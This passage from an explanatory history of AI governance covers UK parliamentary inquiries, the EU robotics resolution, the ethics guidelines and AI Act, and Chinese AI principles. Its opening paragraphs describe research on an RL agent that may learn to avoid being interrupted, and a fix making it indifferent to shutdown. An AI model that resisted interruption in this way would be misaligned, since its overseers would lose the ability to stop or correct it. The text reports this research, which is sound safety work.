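The MPs also noted work by DeepMind and Oxford on interrupting AI systems, which the press had called a "kill switch". Interruptions can cause problems in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which bring the most reward. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute gave the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, fetch boxes from outside. Whenever it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its owner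 wants the boxes fetched.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposed making the program learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it. The paper showed that one common algorithm, Q-learning, already does this, because it judges a situation by the best action available there, not by what the program did next. Another algorithm needed only a small change. This was an advance on a problem that had seemed philosophical, but it helps only if the operator knows when to interrupt, and Osborne's evidence suggested that operators often could not tell what a system was doing.

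Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute gave oral evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on the long-term prospects for AI. He said that across several surveys, the average expert gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. Asked whether it was too early to research ways of verifying advanced systems, he answered that it was "mostly that not enough people are doing it". He said he would wait with most technologies, because research is easier once there is something to examine, but he made an exception for AI because its effects could be so large.

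He was much more cautious about legislation. He told the MPs that legislators should not try to settle the long-term questions, because it was too early for definitive answers. They should check that any rule they wrote for present systems would still work if the systems became radically more capable. He suggested one such rule, under which a machine could make small decisions alone but a person should be "meaningfully in the loop" for important ones.

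### Too soon to regulate

The committee concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" for AI. Rob Buckingham, a robotics engineer, had warned the MPs against too much red tape at the wrong time. He wanted to test driverless cars openly first, and regulate once people knew more about the problems. The trade body techUK argued that early rules could stifle innovation and cause Britain to lose its lead.

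Some of the strongest evidence against waiting also came from people close to industry. Innovate UK reported a "genuine request" from researchers and companies for legal and ethical rules they could plan around. Mike Wilson of the robot maker ABB said that standards were not keeping up with the technology. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor, pointed out that people trust airlines partly because regulators supervise them closely and investigate every crash. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, noted that if liability were left to the courts, judges would develop the law only after somebody had been harmed.

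The MPs were right that a single set of rules for surgical robots, spam filters and lending software would have made little sense in 2016. They also wrote that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to influence them. To avoid this, they proposed a standing commission that would monitor the technology and tell ministers when it was no longer too soon for general rules. Without the commission, they would have been advising the government to wait without making anyone responsible for deciding when to act.

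### The answer of January 2017

The Alan Turing Institute wrote to the committee within nine days to welcome the proposal. The government did not reply until 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. It said the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and for the humanities, were already doing similar work.

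The Royal Society (2016) had already announced in October that the two academies were conducting a rapid review of how to govern data and technologies that depend on it. The project's co-chairs, Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, welcomed the government's reply (Royal Society, 2017) and took it as a signal that ministers would draw on expert advice to find "the soundest regulation". But a temporary review of data governance is a poor substitute for a permanent commission on AI. In a later report on algorithms (UK Parliament, May 2018), MPs found that the academies had restated important principles of data protection but had not dealt with algorithms more generally.

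Ministers had already shown that they preferred to leave the subject to others. In their first evidence to the 2016 inquiry, they listed people who were discussing AI's effects on society, including legal experts, computer scientists, the academies and the Information Commissioner. The MPs observed that the list did not include the government.

The commission was never created, but the government did legislate on driverless cars. In July 2016 it had proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover accidents that happen while the car is driving itself, and Parliament enacted a version of this in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. An injured person can claim from the insurer, which can then pursue the manufacturer. The Act set a binding rule about harm from AI while most governments were still writing principles, but the rule covers compensation after a crash rather than the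 safety of the car.

### Three new bodies

The government took more interest in AI as an industry. In March 2017 it announced a review by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then head of the AI company BenevolentAI. They reported in October with 18 recommendations for making Britain the best place in the world for AI businesses. Most of the recommendations were about skills, data, research and getting more organisations to use AI. They proposed an AI Council to bring industry and experts together, and "data trusts", agreed arrangements for sharing data safely between organisations.

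The government answered the review in its Industrial Strategy of November 2017, which announced three bodies:

- The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would review the existing rules and advise the government on "ethical, safe and innovative" uses of data and AI. It had £9 million.
- The Office for Artificial Intelligence, a unit of civil servants from two departments, would carry out the government's AI policy and encourage the use of AI across the economy.
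- The AI Council, led by industry, would champion research and a more diverse workforce.

None of these bodies could inspect a system, demand information from a company or impose a fine. The Centre came closest to the commission MPs had wanted, and they welcomed it in 2018. Ministers had promised to give the Centre a basis in law, and MPs asked the government to make it report to Parliament every year once that happened. The funding reflected ministers' priorities. The Centre had £9 million, less than a hundredth of the almost £1 billion in the agreement with the AI industry that ministers announced in April 2018.

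### The Lords set superintelligence aside

In June 2017, the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones. The committee received 223 written submissions, heard evidence in person from witnesses including Nick Bostrom, and visited DeepMind and Cambridge. It published its report, *AI in the UK*, on 16 April 2018.

The peers gave very little weight to superintelligence, Bostrom's subject. In their report, "artificial intelligence" meant narrow AI, built for particular tasks, unless stated otherwise. They wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI, citing written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. In their summary, they described many of the hopes and fears about AI as "out of kilter with reality". They discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real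 risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

This was a defensible description of the systems of early 2018 but a weaker basis for policy, because slow progress so far does not show that progress will stay slow. The peers also doubted that the current excitement would last, given the history of "AI winters", when funding and enthusiasm collapsed. The White House committee had been just as sceptical about the near term, but it had at least asked officials to watch for milestones on the way to general AI. OpenAI published its first GPT language model two months after the Lords reported.

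The safety institutes had more success persuading the peers about misuse, a risk they could take seriously without believing in superintelligence. The peers cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by 26 experts from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, OpenAI and elsewhere. It warned that AI could write personalised fraudulent emails in bulk, which had previously taken criminals time and effort. The peers recommended that applicants for public AI research funding should have to show that they had considered how others might misuse their work.

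### Five principles and one hard demand

The Lords agreed with the Commons on regulation. They said a law specifically about AI was "not appropriate at this stage", and that existing regulators should handle AI in their own sectors, with enough money and power to do so. This is a sensible way to govern a program that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator already knows how to recognize a dangerous device. It works less well when one model can draft contracts, give medical advice and write software, because no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself.

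The peers proposed a code of five principles, which could later form the basis of a law:

1. Developers should build AI for the common good.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over their data.
4. Every citizen should have a right to the education needed to flourish alongside AI.
5. AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings, as the committee's online summary, also titled *AI in the UK*, puts it.

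The fifth principle is the only one that comes close to the long-term worry about control, and it is hard to apply even to ordinary products. The peers opened their report with a story set in the near future, in which "Sarah" from the bank helps a customer replace a card. The customer soon realises that Sarah is software, and doesn't particularly mind. Whether the software breaks the principle depends on the meaning of "deceive", which an enforceable rule would have to define.

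In a tougher demand, the Lords said they thought it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. They accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until researchers found a way to explain their decisions. They also wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if they were less accurate. Companies would have had to meet a condition before releasing a system, an approach that the White House report had also favoured in principle but that no American agency could enforce.

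### What the government said in June 2018

The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) was friendly in tone but conceded little. Ministers agreed that transparency was important, but warned that too much emphasis on it could deter developers and that achieving it could be "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning. They treated that difficulty as a reason to relax the requirement, whereas the Lords had seen it as a reason to delay deployment.

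The government passed many of the remaining requests to the three new bodies. The Lords had asked industry to set up a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI was making important decisions about them, and to learn from a "largely ineffective" scheme for online advertising. The government promised to raise the matter with the AI Council, whose members it had not yet chosen, and left the decision to individual businesses in the meantime. The Lords also wanted the Law Commission, which reviews the law for Parliament, to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. The government said the three bodies would consult the commission as appropriate, according to Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*.

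The one enforceable protection ministers could point to was the Data Protection Act 2018, which accompanied the European Union's data protection regulation and restricted significant decisions made about people by automated processing alone. Where the law allowed such a decision, the organisation responsible had to tell the person affected, who could ask for a human to reconsider it. Parliament loosened these restrictions in 2025.

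| Recommendation | What was done |
|---|---|
| Standing commission on AI (Commons, 2016) | The government declined. Its later Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had a similar advisory role. |
| Legal basis and annual reports to Parliament for the Centre (Commons, 2018) | The government had promised the legal basis but never legislated for it. |
| No high-impact system without a full explanation (Lords, 2018) | The government warned against overemphasising transparency. No general rule followed. |
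| Clear law on liability (Lords, 2018) | Parliament legislated for self-driving vehicles. The Law Commission published a general discussion paper on AI in 2025. |
| National code of five principles (Lords, 2018) | The government did not adopt it. In 2023 it gave regulators five principles of its own, without legal force. |
| Global summit on norms for AI (Lords, 2018) | Britain hosted a summit on the most advanced AI in November 2023. |

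### What became of the three bodies

A House of Lords committee reviewed progress in December 2020. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*, the committee found that the government needed to coordinate its AI policy better and move from defining AI ethics to putting them into practice. In its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the UK government welcomed the committee's positive remarks and accepted that there was no room for complacency.

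The government disbanded the AI Council in 2023. The Office for Artificial Intelligence became part of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that year and later ceased to exist as a separate unit. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lost its outside advisory board in 2023 and became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, within the same department, in February 2024. The centre had worked with other officials to develop a standard form on which public bodies explain the algorithms they use, and in 2024 the government made the form compulsory for its own departments.

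The AI Council's most influential act was probably its call in January 2021 for a national AI strategy, which the government published that September. In it, ministers said the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and promised to work with defence and security officials and leading researchers on preventing catastrophic risks. The Lords had set that subject aside three years earlier. The statement created no duty or new body, but officials who wanted to work on the problem could now cite government policy.

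### Did the inquiries lead to the AI Safety Institute?

In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, with £100 million in funding. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, whose researchers test advanced models for dangerous abilities and study how to keep such models under control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to focus on crime and national security and drop questions of bias and free speech, though it has continued to fund alignment research.

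The Lords had called for a summit five years before Bletchley, but they wanted norms for AI in general, while Bletchley was about the most advanced models and the dangers they might pose. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up separately, not out of the Lords' work, the Centre for Data Ethics or the AI Council. The government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce and disbanded the council in the same year.

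The timing fits better with a response to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and to the public warnings about extinction that many leading researchers gave within months. By June 2023 two old political opponents, the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague, were calling for Britain to lead the world in safe AI. The policy did not start with them either, since *A New National Purpose* asked the government to speed up and enlarge initiatives it had already announced.

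The research institutes seem to have done more than the parliamentary inquiries to prepare for the AI Safety Institute. They had been briefing MPs and officials since 2016, and they trained people whom the government later needed. Jade Leung, who became the AI Safety Institute's chief technology officer, had worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute. The inquiries heard from these researchers and made AI a normal subject for Parliament, which probably helped a little. The government would very likely have founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 even without the inquiries.

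The institute has far more technical expertise than the commission that MPs asked for in 2016 would have had, but it also began without legal powers, and it tests models with the agreement of the companies that make them. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the government accepted in January 2025 that Britain needed legislation specific to AI and promised to consult on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill to do this by the end of that year.

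## How did the European Union move from robot liability to ethics guidelines?

The European Union began with the question of who should pay when a robot that learns for itself injures someone. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked for a law to settle it. The European Commission, which normally has to propose a law before the EU can pass one, did not draft a law on robots. Instead, it funded AI research and appointed a group of experts, who published ethics guidelines in April 2019. Neither the Parliament's resolution nor the guidelines were legally binding, but some of their content became law in 2024.

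### A gap in the law on faulty products

The Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015, the same month as the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, was the member in charge of the text. Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, argued that existing rules would fail for robots that could learn.

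A 1985 EU directive requires the victim of a faulty product to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If a care robot leaves the factory exactly as designed but learns dangerous behaviour in its owner's home, anyone it harms may be unable to identify a defect, and the maker and owner may both have been unable to foresee what the robot would do.

Delvaux's draft of May 2016 proposed strict liability as the rule. The victim would have to prove only that damage occurred and that the robot's behaviour caused it. Producers would have to insure their robots, as car owners insure their cars, and a fund would pay when no insurance covered the harm. The draft also called for a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI.

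The full Parliament adopted its version on 16 February 2017, by a vote of more than three to one. Most of the demands had been softened in the final text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Strict liability as the rule | The Commission should assess whether strict liability or "risk management" is better |
| Effect of a robot's autonomy | The more autonomous the robot, the less responsible other people are | The more autonomous the robot, the more responsible its trainer is |
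| European agency | Create one | Consider designating one |
| Register | For advanced robots | For specific categories of robot, where necessary |
| Electronic persons | A legal status with "specific rights and obligations" | A possible status "in the long run"; no mention of rights |
| Work and welfare | Consider a basic income; make companies disclose how many smart robots they use | No equivalent |

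"Risk management" would place liability on whoever was best able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects, even if they had not been careless. The change in the second row is an improvement because the draft would have let a company reduce its responsibility by building a less predictable machine.

In a voluntary charter annexed to the resolution, members also asked designers to fit kill switches, make a robot's decisions traceable and let users undo its last actions. In the resolution itself, they said advanced robots should carry a "black box" that recorded the logic behind each decision.

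The definition of a "smart robot" soon became outdated. It required at least a minor physical form, so a register based on it would have left out software running on a company's servers. Members had asked for a law to cover developments over the next 10 to 15 years, but ChatGPT, which is software of this kind, came out less than six years later.

### Why the Commission could say no

The Parliament cannot normally introduce a bill. Under Article 225 of the EU's founding treaty, it can ask the Commission to propose one, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons, as EUbusiness explained before the vote. The resolution therefore placed no duty on robot makers and required the Commission only to respond.

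Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, recognised the report as crucial, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The EU already had a public-private robotics partnership, Sparc, which brought researchers and companies together and looked into ethical and legal questions. In its formal reply in May 2017, the Commission announced work on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding, according to the National Law Review. It did not offer the directive on robots that the Parliament had requested.

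### "The survival of the species"

Delvaux's draft contained one of the starkest warnings about AI in any official document of the period. It said that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within "a few decades" and that, if people did not prepare, this might threaten their ability to control AI and "to ensure the survival of the species".

The passage was a recital, one of the introductory clauses that explain why a text is needed. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) lists the changes that committee members proposed that October, including some to this recital. Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, three liberals, proposed deleting it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed keeping the idea that AI could surpass people but cutting everything about control and survival. Delvaux herself proposed replacing "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective".

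The European Parliament's final resolution adopts both Delvaux's vaguer date and Voss's cut. It keeps only the possibility that AI will one day overtake human intelligence, without explaining why that might matter.

Members did add two related requests to the draft. They considered it essential that people keep control over intelligent machines "at all times", and they asked the Commission and national governments to encourage research into possible long-term risks. The White House had reached much the same position four months earlier, favoring research into the long-term problem but not legislation. Notis Marias, a Greek member, also proposed a recital citing Stephen Hawking's objections to AI, but the Parliament left it out.

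### Electronic persons

The press paid far more attention to one of six options that members had asked the Commission to study. This option would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

Supporters compared the idea to the legal status of companies, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued, although nobody thinks they are conscious. A robot with a similar status would have its own money, from an insurance scheme or a fund, and victims would claim against that. In *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018), Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, said legal status "doesn't mean the robot is self-conscious, or can marry another robot". She also said the usual rules would stop working once robots were fully autonomous.

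Nathalie Nevejans, a French law professor, organised an open letter to the Commission against electronic personhood. She wrote in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* that she had modelled it on Elon Musk's open letter. It had 156 signatories from 14 countries in April 2018 and 257 signatories by June. The signatories called electronic personhood "nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Euronews (2018) reported, and made three main arguments against it.

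- The premise was false. It was still possible to trace the harm a robot did to a human being, and the belief that it was not came from science fiction and an exaggerated view of what robots could do.
- No existing kind of legal person fitted. If robots had the status of human beings, they might acquire human rights, including rights to pay and citizenship, according to Daily Sabah's *Giving robots legal status breaches human rights, experts warn EU* (2018). The company model did not fit either, since a company has people behind it who direct and represent it.
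- Manufacturers would benefit. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at Sheffield, called the proposal "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility".

*Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), by a lawyer who signed after a seminar in Utrecht, also objected to the Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control. It argued that even a very simple program that follows fixed rules might be "taking decisions" in that sense, and that somebody always has to build the machine first.

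Delvaux replied that the experts had read only part of her report. She told Hansens, in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, that the Parliament had never intended to give robots such rights. She said it had asked the Commission to study a legal status for robots, not to create one, and that she preferred to hold responsible whoever was best placed to prevent the risk.

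She was right about the wording, and the final text had already dropped the mention of a robot's "rights". But the same paragraph of the resolution gives Sharkey's suspicion some support. Another of its six options would have limited the liability of manufacturers who paid into a compensation fund. If the fund had been too small, the victim could have borne the difference. Compulsory insurance could pay victims just as well without making the robot a legal person, so it is hard to see what personhood would have added. *Robot as Legal Person* (Avila Negri, 2021) makes a related criticism, that supporters modelled robot personhood on that of companies without considering the problems companies already cause.

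The Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020. In a new resolution on liability, which Voss steered, members stated that AI systems have no legal personality. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. The EU did adopt a more general reform in 2024, a revised product liability directive that treats software, including AI, as a product and lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive will give the victim of the care robot a better chance in court, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, almost ten years after the original resolution.

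### Article 22

While the Parliament was debating future robots, the EU already had an enforceable rule about automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in April 2016 and which took effect in May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. It applies when three conditions are met:

1. The decision is about an individual.
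2. It rests solely on automated processing of data.
3. It has legal effects for that person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", though lawyers have long argued over how much explanation that requires.

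Violations can cost a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so this was binding law. Courts have read it broadly. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision and that its human checks were little more than symbolic. That December the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

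Article 22 does not cover decisions that a human genuinely reviews, even if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the machine for good reasons. It also does not cover accidents, such as a robot crushing a worker's hand, because they are not decisions about a person. It does not require anyone to test a system before using it.

Article 22 of the GDPR is even further from long-term safety. It has the worthwhile purpose of protecting people from automated decisions they cannot appeal. The risk that Bostrom described comes from what a system can do and what goals it has, and neither matters under the rule. A laboratory could train a system more capable than any human without triggering Article 22, as long as it did not use the system to make decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan. The rule comes from a similar provision in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, not from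 the debate that began in 2014.

### Fifty-two experts

The Commission set out its own policy on 25 April 2018 in a communication called "Artificial Intelligence for Europe". A communication announces what the Commission plans to do and has no legal force. This one had three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". Its most definite commitment was €1.5 billion for AI research and innovation by the end of 2020, which the Commission hoped governments and companies would bring to a total of €20 billion. The Commission also promised ethics guidelines.

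In June 2018, the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to write the ethics guidelines. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. Its members came from companies such as Google, IBM and Bosch, from universities, and from consumer and civil rights groups. They included Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 open letter.

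The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its first text, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), on 18 December. The draft stated that it was not legally binding, not an official Commission document and no substitute for regulation. It listed ten requirements for trustworthy AI and invited public comment. The group received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Some critics rejected the whole approach, including the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*.

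The final guidelines followed on 8 April 2019. By then the group had merged the ten requirements into seven:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed choices and step in;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency, including explanations and honesty about whether a user is dealing with a machine;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
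- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability, including audits and redress for people whom a system has harmed.

The requirement on robustness and safety is the closest to AI safety as engineers understood it. Under it, developers should take a preventive approach to risk, so that a system reliably behaves as they intend, even when its surroundings change or someone tries to manipulate it. The experts divided the requirement into four parts.

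1. Resilience to attack. Developers should protect the data, the model and the equipment it runs on. An attacker who tampers with the training data, for example, can change how the system behaves.
2. A fallback plan. If something goes wrong, the system might switch from statistical methods to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before it continues. The greater the danger, the stronger the precautions should be.
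3. Accuracy. Where developers cannot avoid occasional errors, the system should indicate how likely they are.
4. Reliability and reproducibility. The system should work across a range of inputs and situations, and other people should be able to repeat a test and get the same behaviour.

This advice is sound and matches several of the near-term problems that American officials had listed in 2016. But none of the four parts deals with a badly chosen goal. The robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again could be secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible. The guidelines also set no thresholds, such as an acceptable error rate, so two companies could follow them in good faith and reach very different levels of safety. More than 350 organisations took part in a trial of the accompanying checklist, and the group published a revised version for voluntary use in July 2020.

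### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The members disagreed most about what AI should never do. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a law firm's commentary, describes how the published draft differed from an earlier one that leaked before December 2018. The leaked text had a section of "Red Lines", uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the published draft, the same section covered "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, mass scoring of citizens and lethal autonomous weapons. The experts admitted that they had not agreed on how serious these concerns were.

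The experts called a fifth item, on longer-term risks, "highly controversial". It covered three possibilities: artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. They explained in a footnote that such general AI might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in. They thought such events very unlikely, but recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty because the harm could be very great, the same reasoning as in Russell and colleagues' home-insurance argument.

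| | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-term risks | Three examples in the main text, with an explanation of how alignment could fail | A shorter passage; the examples are in a footnote, which adds that many people find them unrealistic |
| What to do about them | Invest in reducing uncertainty | Assess the subject regularly |
| Citizen scoring | A critical concern; people should have a way to opt out where possible | Still a concern, not a prohibition |
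| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a legally binding position | The same support |

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, published his complaint in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day the final version appeared. He wrote that he and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando had spent months drafting the red lines, which covered autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, any AI that people could no longer understand and control. Ala-Pietilä then asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and members who wanted a "positive vision" insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" too. Metzinger counted only four ethicists among the 52 members. He called the result an example of "ethics washing", in which an industry promotes ethical debate to delay real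 regulation.

The leaked draft confirms that the wording changed, but the evidence for who pressed for the change, and why, is mainly Metzinger's own account. There are also reasonable answers to his complaint. Voluntary guidelines cannot prohibit anything, so a "red line" in them would have sounded strong but carried no penalty. In June 2019 the group's second report, on policy, recommended a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. Metzinger himself thought the guidelines, despite their faults, were the best in the world at the time.

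These answers work well for citizen scoring, because the recommendation led towards a law, but less well for AI beyond human control, because no later document from the group took up that red line. If the ethics text had kept it, 52 experts would at least have been on record as supporting it.

### What reached the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Its recitals cite the 2019 guidelines and list all seven of their requirements. Most of the Act's binding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit or policing, or as safety components in regulated products.

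| Earlier idea | In the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems must be suitably accurate, robust and secure |
| Transparency | High-risk systems must keep logs and come with instructions; chatbots must make clear that they are machines |
| Non-discrimination | Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias |
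| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly left to voluntary codes |
| Ban on citizen scoring | Binding since February 2025 |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | None; the Act exempts military systems |
| Register of robots (2017) | A public database of most high-risk systems, including software |
| European agency (2017) | An AI Office, but inside the Commission |
| Electronic persons (2017) | None |

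Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027. Even on the original dates, the robustness requirement of April 2019 would have taken more than seven years to become compulsory.

In 2018 the expert group could not agree that long-term risk was a concern, but the subject later returned to EU law through rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for these models. Governments and members of the Parliament added them during negotiations, largely in response to ChatGPT. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report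 serious incidents. The recitals include problems of control and "alignment with human intent" among those risks. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four risks they must assess.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

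The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's power over a system that a company trains but does not release is therefore doubtful, although loss of control could begin with such a system as easily as with one on sale.

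## What did China, Japan, Canada and Singapore adopt?

Between 2016 and 2019, China adopted a national AI strategy and two sets of principles, Japan drafted guidelines for developers, Singapore published a framework for companies, and Canada issued a directive on automated decisions. Only the Canadian directive was binding, and it applied only to the federal government. It did not deal with long-term safety, which the Chinese and Japanese texts at least mentioned.

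### China's three deadlines

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, with goals for three dates.

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Law and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI "security" |
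| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws |

A plan of this kind instructs ministries and provincial governments. It put no duties on companies and set no penalties. Most of it is about research, industry, public services and defence, but the State Council also ordered work on several kinds of safeguard:

- Supervision. Developers would be accountable for a system's design and the authorities would supervise its use, so that oversight covered the whole process from algorithm to application.
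- Evaluation. Officials would develop test methods and a shared test platform, certify products, and look at a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability.
- Early warning. The government would monitor AI for dangers and try to forecast where the technology was going.
- Liability. Researchers would study civil and criminal responsibility, and safety laws would come first for driverless cars and service robots.

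Supervision from the design stage would start earlier than under the EU's AI Act, which exempts research before a product reaches the market. But China's State Council did not specify who would inspect a design or what result a system needed to pass. It directed officials to concentrate on AI's effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

### One word for safety and security

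The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator has to choose between them each time. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) uses "safe" in the plan's opening chapter, where the State Council promises the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", and "security" in the section on supervision.

The choice of translation affects what an English reader thinks the section is about. "Security supervision" sounds like protection against spies and hackers, and the section does begin with national security and state secrets. But it also covers uncertainty and interpretability, which an engineer would examine in a system that might fail without any attacker. Both readings are legitimate, so the number of times "safety" appears in a translation is not a reliable measure of official concern.

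"Controllable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an operator can switch a machine off, but Chinese officials also use the phrase "secure and controllable" for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The State Council came closer to expressing a fear of losing control in a clause on international cooperation, which listed "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together. The Chinese word for alienation is the one Marxists use when something people have made comes to dominate them. The State Council did not define the term or propose any measure to address it.

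### Two sets of principles in 2019

The Beijing AI Principles of 25 May 2019 were much more explicit. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) led the release. According to the technology news site Packt Hub, the science ministry and the city government back BAAI. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists BAAI's partners in the release as Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

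One of the 15 principles in BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) covers long-term planning. It calls for continuous research on the potential risks of general AI and superintelligence, and for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial in the future. A month earlier, the European Commission's experts had moved their own examples of long-term risk into a footnote. The Beijing principles do not specify who should do or fund the research. They also call for governance to match AI's stage of development, partly to avoid hindering its proper use.

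The lead drafter was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who in 2023 signed an international statement that AI might cause human extinction. He also sat on the national expert committee that published its own eight principles on 17 June 2019. The science ministry had set up this committee, so its text was closer to government policy. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, reported that the aim was "safe, controllable and responsible use" of AI. AGORA, an English-language database of AI policy, uses the word "security" in its summary of the same principles, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

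The committee left out the words "general AI" and "superintelligence", but it called for continued research and forecasting on the potential risks of more advanced AI under the heading of agile governance. Neither set of principles has any means of enforcement. Zeng told China Daily that many AI scientists and engineers had no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of their work, and that education was the key to putting the principles into practice.

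### Japan takes AI to the G7

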